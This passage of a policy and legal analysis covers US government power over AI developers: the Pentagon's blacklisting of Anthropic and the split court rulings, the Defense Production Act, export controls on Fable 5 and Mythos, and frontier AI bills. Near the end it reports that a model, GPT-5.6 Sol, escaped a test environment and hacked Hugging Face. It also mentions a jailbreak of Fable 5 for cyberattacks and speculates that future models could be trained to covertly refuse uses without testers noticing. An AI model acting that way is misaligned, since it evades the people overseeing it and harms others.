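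If the availability of other lenders did matter, the English case is evidence against the claim that governments are more likely to seize firms they can't do without, since the crown turned on its lenders when it could do without them. In research on multinationals, Vivoda (2008) cites Robert Grosse's similar argument that a government has more power when more than two or three companies can supply what it wants, because it can play them off against each other.

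The oil and lending cases are easier to reconcile because in both, the state could use the asset it took without the owners. Oil states took fields that others could operate, though less well. English kings took debts that borrowers already owed, and could collect them without the lenders. A high switching cost therefore gives a state a reason to pressure a firm, but a reason to seize the firm only if the state or another firm can run it.

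### What a government could take from an AI developer

The essay by jhallard also lists the assets a government might seize. The table combines that list with the finances of AI developers described earlier.

| Asset | Use to a government that loses the staff |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Work immediately, but rivals soon have better models |
| Data centers and chips | Another developer could use them within weeks, if it has the engineers |
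| Datasets and training methods | Easy to copy, but hard to fit into another developer's systems |
| Contracts | Customers can leave at renewal, and large computing bills remain |
| Control of the board | Can replace the chief executive, but cannot make researchers work hard |

Researchers can leave, since California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and many senior researchers are already rich enough to give up their shares. The government has some leverage over those who need visas. It could speed up renewals for people at cooperative companies and slow them for everyone else, but jhallard warns that threatening foreign researchers' right to work might do more damage than seizing equipment.

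Much of what researchers know is unwritten, such as which experiments to trust and why an earlier training run failed. Hiring good people does not quickly replace this knowledge. According to jhallard, Meta recruited top researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but still had not caught up with the leading American developers by early 2026.

A developer's lead also fades, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. If that gap holds, a government that seized a leading model but lost the people who built it would soon own something no better than what anyone could download for free. The developer would fall further behind as customers left, because their use of the product provides income and data for training the next model.

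An AI developer's bargaining position with a government therefore weakens more slowly than an oil company's. An oil company provides most of what it has to offer at the start, while a developer has something new to withhold every few months. Data centers are the exception, because they are expensive and cannot be moved. A developer that builds its own, as Anthropic plans to, gives the government more of the fixed assets that it can use as leverage in Vernon's model.

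In the oil model's terms, better AI raises R, the immediate prize, but it normally raises L as well, because a government that drives out the researchers also loses the better models they would have built. By that logic, a seizure would be more likely if officials came to believe that the current AI model was powerful enough to decide a conflict, or that a war would be over before the next model arrived. It would also be more likely if AI could carry on the research without the staff.

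A government could also hand the seized chips and data to a rival developer willing to cooperate. As with replacement lenders, a capable rival reduces what the government loses when the original researchers leave. jhallard doubts the arrangement would last, because a company with state backing and no serious competitors would probably slow down.

The historical cases may exaggerate the danger to American developers in one respect. The oil companies were foreign, and England's Jews were a persecuted minority who depended on the king for protection. American developers can go to court, and many of their employees and shareholders can vote.

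### Four triggers for a takeover

A Cairo Review article forecasts that US control will grow in stages. The government would first demand information, then attach conditions to powerful models. In the third stage, it would draw developers into classified projects and direct some of their computing capacity. It would seriously consider taking ownership only if those measures failed or a crisis intervened. The article names four events that could push the government to the third stage or beyond.

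One is a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, for example in cyber operations or biology, especially if its own developer considers general release unsafe. This had happened by December 2026, at least for cyber operations. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software, because of the harm it could do if misused.

Military dependence is another, and it had largely happened too. The February dispute arose from the military's use of Claude. In early June, three months after the supply chain risk designation, reports indicated that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Anthropic had engineers working inside the agency. But the military was also bringing in other developers' models, so it was coming to depend on advanced AI more than on any one company.

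A third trigger is loss of visibility, when officials learn too late about a major training run, a jump in capability or a release. There was no clear public case of this by early December. The restriction on Fable 5 came closest, since officials apparently heard from Amazon about the suspected way around its safeguards.

The last is a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a major loophole that gives China computing power abroad. No breakthrough had put China ahead by December, but the American lead may have shrunk. In early 2026 jhallard estimated the lead at about seven months, and by December China's best open-weight model was about three months behind. The two figures may not measure the same thing.

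Two of the four triggers had largely occurred without a takeover. The government had demanded access and restricted a release, which are both much easier than buying or seizing a company. A Cairo Review article points out that a direct takeover would raise compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional questions that would be hard to settle quickly. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn nevertheless mentions "potential nationalization" as a response to artificial superintelligence, which the article describes as an early sign of contingency planning.

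## The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

The US military had used Anthropic's models for about two years when it declared the company a security risk in March 2026. Anthropic's terms had ruled out the two disputed uses throughout that time. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on August 27 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of how the relationship broke down. A month later, a second court reached the opposite result under a different law.

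### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military customers had looser terms than the public. They could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence or carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Those two limits were only contractual, as Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

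In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. On January 9, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

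Two episodes from these months became important in court. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports linked this to the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

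At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said many other vendors had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic an ultimatum with a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27 and made two incompatible threats, exclusion and compulsion. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not cooperate during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Some agencies blocked Claude that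 day.

The paperwork came afterward. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2, Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department's components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

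### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations on March 9. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review action under the second law. The table compares Lin's account of the first law with the D.C. Circuit's description of the second in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
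|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense legislation for fiscal 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotaging, maliciously adding unwanted functions to, or otherwise subverting a national security system | Sabotaging, maliciously adding unwanted functions to, extracting data from, or otherwise manipulating an information technology product |
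| Alternatives | The secretary must find that milder measures are not reasonably available and explain why to Congress | The agency head must find that milder measures are not reasonably available |
| Notice to the supplier | No standard hearing before exclusion | Advance notice and a chance to respond, unless the matter is urgent |
| Outcome | Lin set the designation aside | The D.C. Circuit upheld it 2–1 |

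The courts had already diverged in the spring. On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked the Section 3252 designation and the two February orders. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a conflict. As a result, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, Anthropic could not hold Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies, and defense contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

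### Lin's finding of retaliation

The First Amendment bars officials from punishing a company for protected speech. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those measures. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same measures regardless of the speech.

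The government did not contest the deterrent effect, but argued that the dispute involved only a contract negotiation, not speech. Lin disagreed because Amodei had spoken publicly about how far the government should be able to use advanced AI, which is a matter of public concern even when it comes up in a negotiation. She relied on the officials' own written statements as evidence of motive. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", Hegseth had accused it of arrogance, and Michael had written in a memo that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because it behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

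Government lawyers replied that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without going public. Lin noted that the restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised the product, and that officials first mentioned a supply chain risk after the dispute became public. She also read a government filing as conceding that Anthropic could not have escaped the measures by accepting the Pentagon's terms, since officials feared that it might secretly alter a future model anyway. That inference is less convincing, because Hegseth's ultimatum had made the designation depend on whether Anthropic agreed. The refusal and the publicity probably both mattered, since the refusal explains the timing of the threat and anger at the publicity helps explain why the punishment went so far beyond the disputed contract.

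Courts usually give the government more freedom to react to speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. In those cases they weigh its practical interests against the speaker's rights, a test from the 1968 case *Pickering v. Board of Education*. Lin held that this test did not apply, because a customer cannot order other companies to stay away from a supplier. She added that the government would have lost under the test anyway.

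Lin also found that Anthropic was denied due process. Damage to a company's reputation entitles it to a hearing only if it also loses a legal right, and Anthropic had lost the right to compete for federal work. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which held that the Pentagon should have given the Chinese company Hesai notice and a chance to respond before labeling it a "Chinese military company".

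A hearing might have changed the result. Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. Government lawyers later stopped relying on the risk of interference during operations and argued instead that Anthropic might hide changes in a future model.

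Lin concluded that Section 3252 covers covert sabotage and does not reach a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. She also found serious procedural faults. Hegseth had declared that no milder measure would work, but nothing in the record discussed one. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the Pentagon had used one by Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The haste, the shifting explanations and Michael's "very close" email persuaded her that the stated reason was a pretext, and she held the designation arbitrary. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to order contractors to end all business with Anthropic.

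Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic in the ordinary way.

### How the D.C. Circuit read "manipulate"

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September 25 opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. It depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in the 2018 law. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, quotes the majority's definition, "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". The majority took "deny" to mean declining to allow something. Neither definition requires a bad motive, and Katsas wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Under this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and those refusals can deny the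 military a function it wants.

Anthropic pointed out that it had no kill switch. The majority answered that the military will need new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic shapes each one in training. Katsas also noted that Claude's restrictions had stopped tasks for government users more than once. Lin describes one such case from 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version, and says Anthropic worked to fix the problem.

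This argument has a gap. Anthropic and the Pentagon were fighting over contract terms that Anthropic could not enforce technically, not over the restrictions it trains into Claude. The majority's concern makes more sense as a prediction about future versions. A developer that strongly objects to a use could train its next model to refuse it, and the military might not discover this in testing.

According to Bot Mutiny, the majority also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" without examining how each contractor used Claude. It held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic received the supporting materials on March 19 and Hegseth refused to reconsider on June 3. The majority also concluded that due process did not require an earlier hearing, because the Pentagon needed to act quickly. Anthropic had pointed out in March that the Pentagon was banning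 contractors from using Claude while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency.

The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety. It found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, and treated that refusal as separate from protected speech. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had argued in March that refusing the terms was not speech but that a retaliation claim could still succeed. On that view, the two courts disagreed mainly about why officials acted. Lin focused on Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's demand, while the majority's summary of its holding refers to the company's support for more AI regulation. Officials were more plausibly indifferent to Anthropic's views on regulation than to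 its criticism of them, since Michael's memo complained about that criticism.

In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read the law's word "manipulate" as covering only subversive acts carried out by deception, because it ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and put them in its contracts. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Her reading fits the surrounding words, while the majority's would cover almost any software supplier that limits what its product does. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements show which threats it had in mind.

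Both judgments can stand because they concern different laws. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower Section 3252 definition. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive. Until the court acts, Anthropic remains excluded from Pentagon work.

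### The case for refusing a supplier's veto

The Pentagon's position does not depend on Anthropic being a saboteur, because a commander who builds an operation around a tool has to know that it will work and that nobody will dispute its use partway through. If an exception requires a phone call to the supplier, as Michael said Anthropic proposed, the supplier has a say in the operation. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

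In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. But Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, objects to a mission-critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. The argument also concerns democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president but have no say over a company's usage policy.

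AI is also harder to inspect than most military equipment, and a military that cannot fully test a product has to trust its maker. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that Justice Department lawyers told Lin that models are so "enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like hardware. Judge Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

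This argument is a good reason to buy from someone else, and Anthropic had offered to make the switch easy. It is a weaker reason to single out Anthropic, because the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model. It cannot explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sells trucks to the army should have to stop too. The argument better supports the exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld, because contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the Pentagon, and ending the Pentagon's own agreement would not have removed it from military systems. Lin thought that ordinary procurement rules could have dealt with subcontractors, and the record contained no explanation of why those rules would have failed.

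Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also said in February that the department had no interest in the disputed uses, mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was true, the refused uses were worth little to the government at the time. G in the earlier decision rule would then be small, and the benefit of coercion would come almost entirely from d, the value of deterring other suppliers. Lin similarly concluded from the evidence that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, presumably for other AI companies and defense contractors to see.

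### What the exclusion cost, and who filled the gap

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Lin's March injunction blocked most of the measures before anyone could test these forecasts. The observed losses are smaller. One partner, which paid Anthropic several million dollars a year, switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers asked about the risks of staying with the company. In April, the D.C. Circuit found the exact amount of harm "not fully clear", Broadband Breakfast reported.

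Government lawyers pointed to Anthropic's growing revenue and valuation as evidence that it had suffered no stigma. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after her injunction. The growth still suggests that the surviving designation, which covers only Pentagon work, has done limited damage to a company with a large commercial business. The government's lawyers had also narrowed the Section 3252 designation in court. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told Lin that it would not stop contractors from using Claude on work for other customers, or even from using it under a general license to write software for a Pentagon system. Hegseth's public order had been far broader, and contractors had begun reconsidering their ties with Anthropic in response.

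In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safety measures in OpenAI's same-day Pentagon deal "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them. Many others in the industry supported Anthropic in court. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities, and several trade associations warned that their members could face the same treatment. Under the decision rule, this support made Anthropic harder to coerce, but OpenAI's contract had a larger effect in the other direction because it made Anthropic easier to replace.

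The government kept dealing with Anthropic. After the company announced Mythos on April 7, it gave government partners access and provided free resources to national security customers. Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17 to discuss working together. Around that time, according to news reports in the court record, NASA and the National Security Agency began deploying the model. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, which was then defending its exclusion of Anthropic in court. Lin saw this as further evidence that officials did not regard Anthropic as a saboteur.

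### Evidence for the two views

Anthropic kept both restrictions, and the government did not make it hand over Claude without them. That was a success for a company facing threats from a president, though a court was responsible for much of it. The refusal did not constrain the Pentagon, which had another supplier the same day, and nothing suggests that it gave up any operation because Anthropic refused.

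The opposing view explains the result little better. The government punished Anthropic but gained neither the disputed uses of Claude nor any lasting influence over the company. It also said it could replace Anthropic, whereas the capture argument predicts that governments will pressure suppliers they cannot replace. Officials probably overstated how easily they could replace Claude, since they wanted six months to remove it and threatened Anthropic with prosecution if it obstructed them.

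Mythos is a better test because it gave Anthropic a product that agencies wanted despite the ban. Officials responded by seeking Anthropic's cooperation, which suggests that a capability lead can win a company better treatment even from a government that has called it hostile. How much independence Anthropic preserved depends on the terms. If the National Security Agency accepted the two restrictions to get Mythos, Anthropic's lead won it the terms it had failed to get in February. But Anthropic may instead have relaxed the restrictions to regain access, which the government's threats had not made it do.

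## Legal powers to compel, restrict or seize an AI developer

US supply chain risk laws let the Pentagon keep a supplier out of military work. The government might also be able to use the Defense Production Act to force a developer to supply a model on terms it has refused, and export controls have already led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Taking over a developer would be much harder, because the president would need authority from Congress and the government would have to pay the owners.

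### The Defense Production Act

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says Hegseth's February threat probably referred to Title I of the act. Title I lets the president issue priority orders, which require a company to serve the government before its other customers. The president only has to judge that an order is necessary or appropriate to promote national defense. An AI developer that received one would have to provide the same model that everyone else gets. Agencies regularly use priority orders, including for software, and the Anthropic dispute was not about these orders.

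Title I also gives the president a broader power to make a company accept a contract it does not want, and to allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions seem necessary. Courts have barely tested this power. During the Korean War, the government used allocation to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. James Baker, a former chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces, has documented that the government has made little use of the power since.

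Lawyers disagree about whether this power covers a product on terms the company does not offer. If the Pentagon had ordered Claude without the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the government would have argued that it was buying the same model on different terms, and that the act lets the president set conditions. Anthropic would have argued that the limits are part of the service and that it sells Claude to no one without them. Commerce Department rules let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its usual terms of sale, unless Commerce directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language arguably favors the government.

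Such an order would have changed little in practice, because Anthropic could neither see nor block what the military did with Claude. It would mainly have stopped the disputed uses from breaching a contract.

An order to retrain Claude without its built-in refusals would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Federal agencies have read the act as letting the government make companies produce things they do not ordinarily supply. Baker replies that if Congress meant that, it should have said so clearly. Under the major questions doctrine, courts are also skeptical when an agency claims vast authority from an ambiguous law. The government's best textual argument is that the act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item.

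The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which lets courts issue orders to fill procedural gaps. In one of those cases, a federal magistrate judge in New York refused because Congress had chosen not to grant the power the FBI wanted. The Defense Production Act would give the government a stronger legal basis, since it expressly allows compulsion. An order to retrain a model would also raise an unsettled First Amendment question. If a developer's training choices are editorial decisions, the order would force the company to express values it rejects. An expert told Courthouse News that the government has never used the Defense Production Act to dictate a company's terms of service or to compel a product that its maker considers unsafe.

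A company that defied an order would risk criminal penalties, so Rozenshtein expects it to comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order. Getting one can take days, and the government would have what it ordered in the meantime, which might be long enough for a single military operation. As of February, the act had been extended only through September 2026, so any order after that would depend on Congress extending it again.

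In June the administration pursued a similar goal through purchasing. It told agencies in a national security memorandum to use contract clauses "or other means" to ensure that no company could disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system that the military depends on. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the memorandum as an instruction to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. A company can avoid such a clause by not selling to the government, but a Defense Production Act order would remove that option.

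### Export controls and the June 2026 shutdown

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a license before a US company sends sensitive civilian technology abroad. The requirement can also cover giving the technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which counts as a "deemed export". Commerce can impose the requirement on a single company through a private "is informed" letter. According to Just Security, a national security law journal, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Officials need only find a risk of dangerous use, even if the company has broken no rule.

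On June 10, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for mandatory outside testing of powerful models. Two days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026).

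The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. To obey it and still serve Americans, Anthropic would have had to determine the citizenship of each of the product's hundreds of millions of users. Instead, it switched off both models for everyone. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose, presumably by making the order's consequences visible. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost that access within days.

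The ban stemmed from an Amazon researcher's report that a jailbreak, or way around the safeguards, might let attackers use Fable 5 for cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to the White House. Anthropic replied that models already on the market posed the same risk, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The former White House AI adviser Dean Ball called the ban "baffling" because it shut out close allies while the administration was willing to loosen controls on chip sales to China.

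Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 it dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of trusted American companies and agencies, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes that day's letter as saying Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases". The letter did not elaborate. On June 30 Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, and by July 1 Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide.

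The main legal objection is that nothing had left the country, because Anthropic's models run on its suppliers' servers and users abroad receive only answers. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog asks whether a company that answers a foreigner's prompt has "exported" anything. The government's reasoning, as Reddie describes it, is that access to a strong model can resemble access to technical knowledge, which export law has long controlled. He considers it debatable whether existing law supports this reasoning.

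The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) also raised a procedural objection in a letter of June 18, asking whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice process that the law requires before officials control an "emerging technology". S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required. Kessler's answer is plausible if Commerce relied on its separate power to stop particular military or intelligence uses, the kind of power Lutnick cited.

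Commerce withdrew the controls before a court had settled either question. A lawsuit would have been harder to win than Anthropic's case before Judge Lin, because the 2018 act exempts export decisions from the ordinary review in which a judge asks whether an agency acted arbitrarily. The supply chain designation had failed that test. To defeat the export controls, Anthropic would have had to show that Commerce lacked the power to impose them or had violated the Constitution.

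### A voluntary process that may work like a license

On June 2, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed the executive order on early access, which rejects licensing. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains the process. The government uses classified tests to decide which models the order covers. The 30-day review comes before the developer's trusted partners get the model, and public release usually comes later still, so the total delay can exceed 30 days. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days for the review.

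The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the process is voluntary in name only. Later in June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. In early August, the administration reportedly completed the detailed framework but did not publish it. The White House has since given developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

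The argument is stronger when the two June measures are read together. The executive order disclaims any threat and sets no penalty for a developer that skips the review, but the developer knows that Commerce has used export law to shut down a rival's models with one letter, so export law still puts pressure on it to take part. The public evidence is still limited to one forced withdrawal and one restricted launch, which falls short of a rule that every model needs approval. But the arrangement gives developers less protection than a licensing law would. Such a law would normally set criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal, while the current framework has no published terms.

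### Seizure and the duty to pay

The leading case on seizure is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Harry Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep them running. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no power to seize them. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power when it rewrote labor law in 1947.

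Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has become the standard guide to presidential power. It holds that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. A president who seized an AI developer by executive order alone would therefore probably lose in court. The Defense Production Act once included a power to requisition property, but Truman had not used its procedures, and Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A 1948 conscription law still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a military order for "articles or materials", but a model running in a data center is probably neither.

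The government can benefit from seizing an AI developer even if a court later rules the seizure unlawful. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills eight weeks after he ordered it, and the companies got their mills back in working order. If officials copied a model during a seizure, a court could order them to delete the weights, but the company would have to trust that they had done so, and the government would still have what it learned from the model.

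A lawful seizure would be expensive because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation", which courts normally set at market value, when it takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property, so a developer's secret weights and training methods probably do too. The owners may have to sue for the money after the government takes possession.

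Being indispensable to the government does little to raise the compensation a developer would be owed if it were seized. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), a dispute over a tugboat taken in the Second World War, the Supreme Court held that the government need not pay for the part of the boat's price that its own wartime demand had created. A developer's value to commercial customers would still count, and this makes up most of the leading developers' value.

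The need to pay compensation also gives officials a reason to restrict a company rather than take ownership of it. Courts rarely treat a regulation that temporarily blocks a company's sales as a taking, so the company can seldom recover its losses. The government therefore probably paid no compensation for the June shutdown, though it took Anthropic's best products off the market for more than two weeks.

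### Dangerous models and critical companies

One argument for strong powers is that a model that helps attackers break into hospitals or power grids could do serious damage before an ordinary lawsuit reached a judge. The Office of Rep. Lieu cites OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed a law requiring a reliable way to shut such systems down. Their announcement says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models.

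In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, argue that the government must set binding safety standards because companies cannot be trusted to write their own. The groups say companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. This argument is strongest for a pivotal firm, since the developer with the most capable model is likely to be the first to build a dangerous one. If officials face a real emergency without a suitable law, they will probably stretch an unsuitable one, as they did in June. The company may then have fewer protections than a law written for the purpose would give it.

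Officials could use an emergency power to punish a critic. Anthropic was in court against the administration when the June letter arrived, and Just Security describes a widespread suspicion that senior officials were favoring some companies over others. But the evidence of retaliation is much weaker than in the supply chain case. Amazon's warning is another possible explanation, Commerce lifted the ban within three weeks, and OpenAI also had to limit a release even though it had accepted the Pentagon's terms. However, the letter gives no reasons, so a judge would have little to examine, whereas in the supply chain case Judge Lin could infer a motive from what officials had written about Anthropic.

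Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on releases may matter more than the ban. If it gives officials a continuing say over when new models come out, the government will have gained lasting influence over the company, which would be a form of state capture. The usual argument about pivotal firms is that governments will pressure a firm that withholds something they want. This case would not fit that argument very well, because officials thought Fable 5 was dangerous and restricted it for that reason.

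### Three bills before Congress

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
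| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Power over releases | Orders against dangerous models | Approval needed before release | The commerce secretary can block a release |

The FRONTIER Act would do the most to limit officials' discretion, at least in the version Rep. Trahan's office published in July. The commerce secretary could suspend a model only for an "imminent catastrophic risk", which means a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Under the procedure described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a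 quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington.

Under those rules, Lutnick would have had to give reasons in the June dispute and state what Anthropic could do to get the order lifted. Anthropic's main defense, that other models on the market posed the same risk, would also have carried legal weight, because the bill counts help with a cyber weapon only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". The time limits would have made no difference, since the ban lasted only 18 days.

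The July version also made these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. In Jackson's terms, Congress would have moved the president's authority to do so by other means from uncertain to weakest. But an official could still have restricted the same model on other grounds, such as its possible use by a foreign military, and Lutnick's letter cited laws on that subject. The bill's emergency section also did not limit the power to compel supply under the Defense Production Act.

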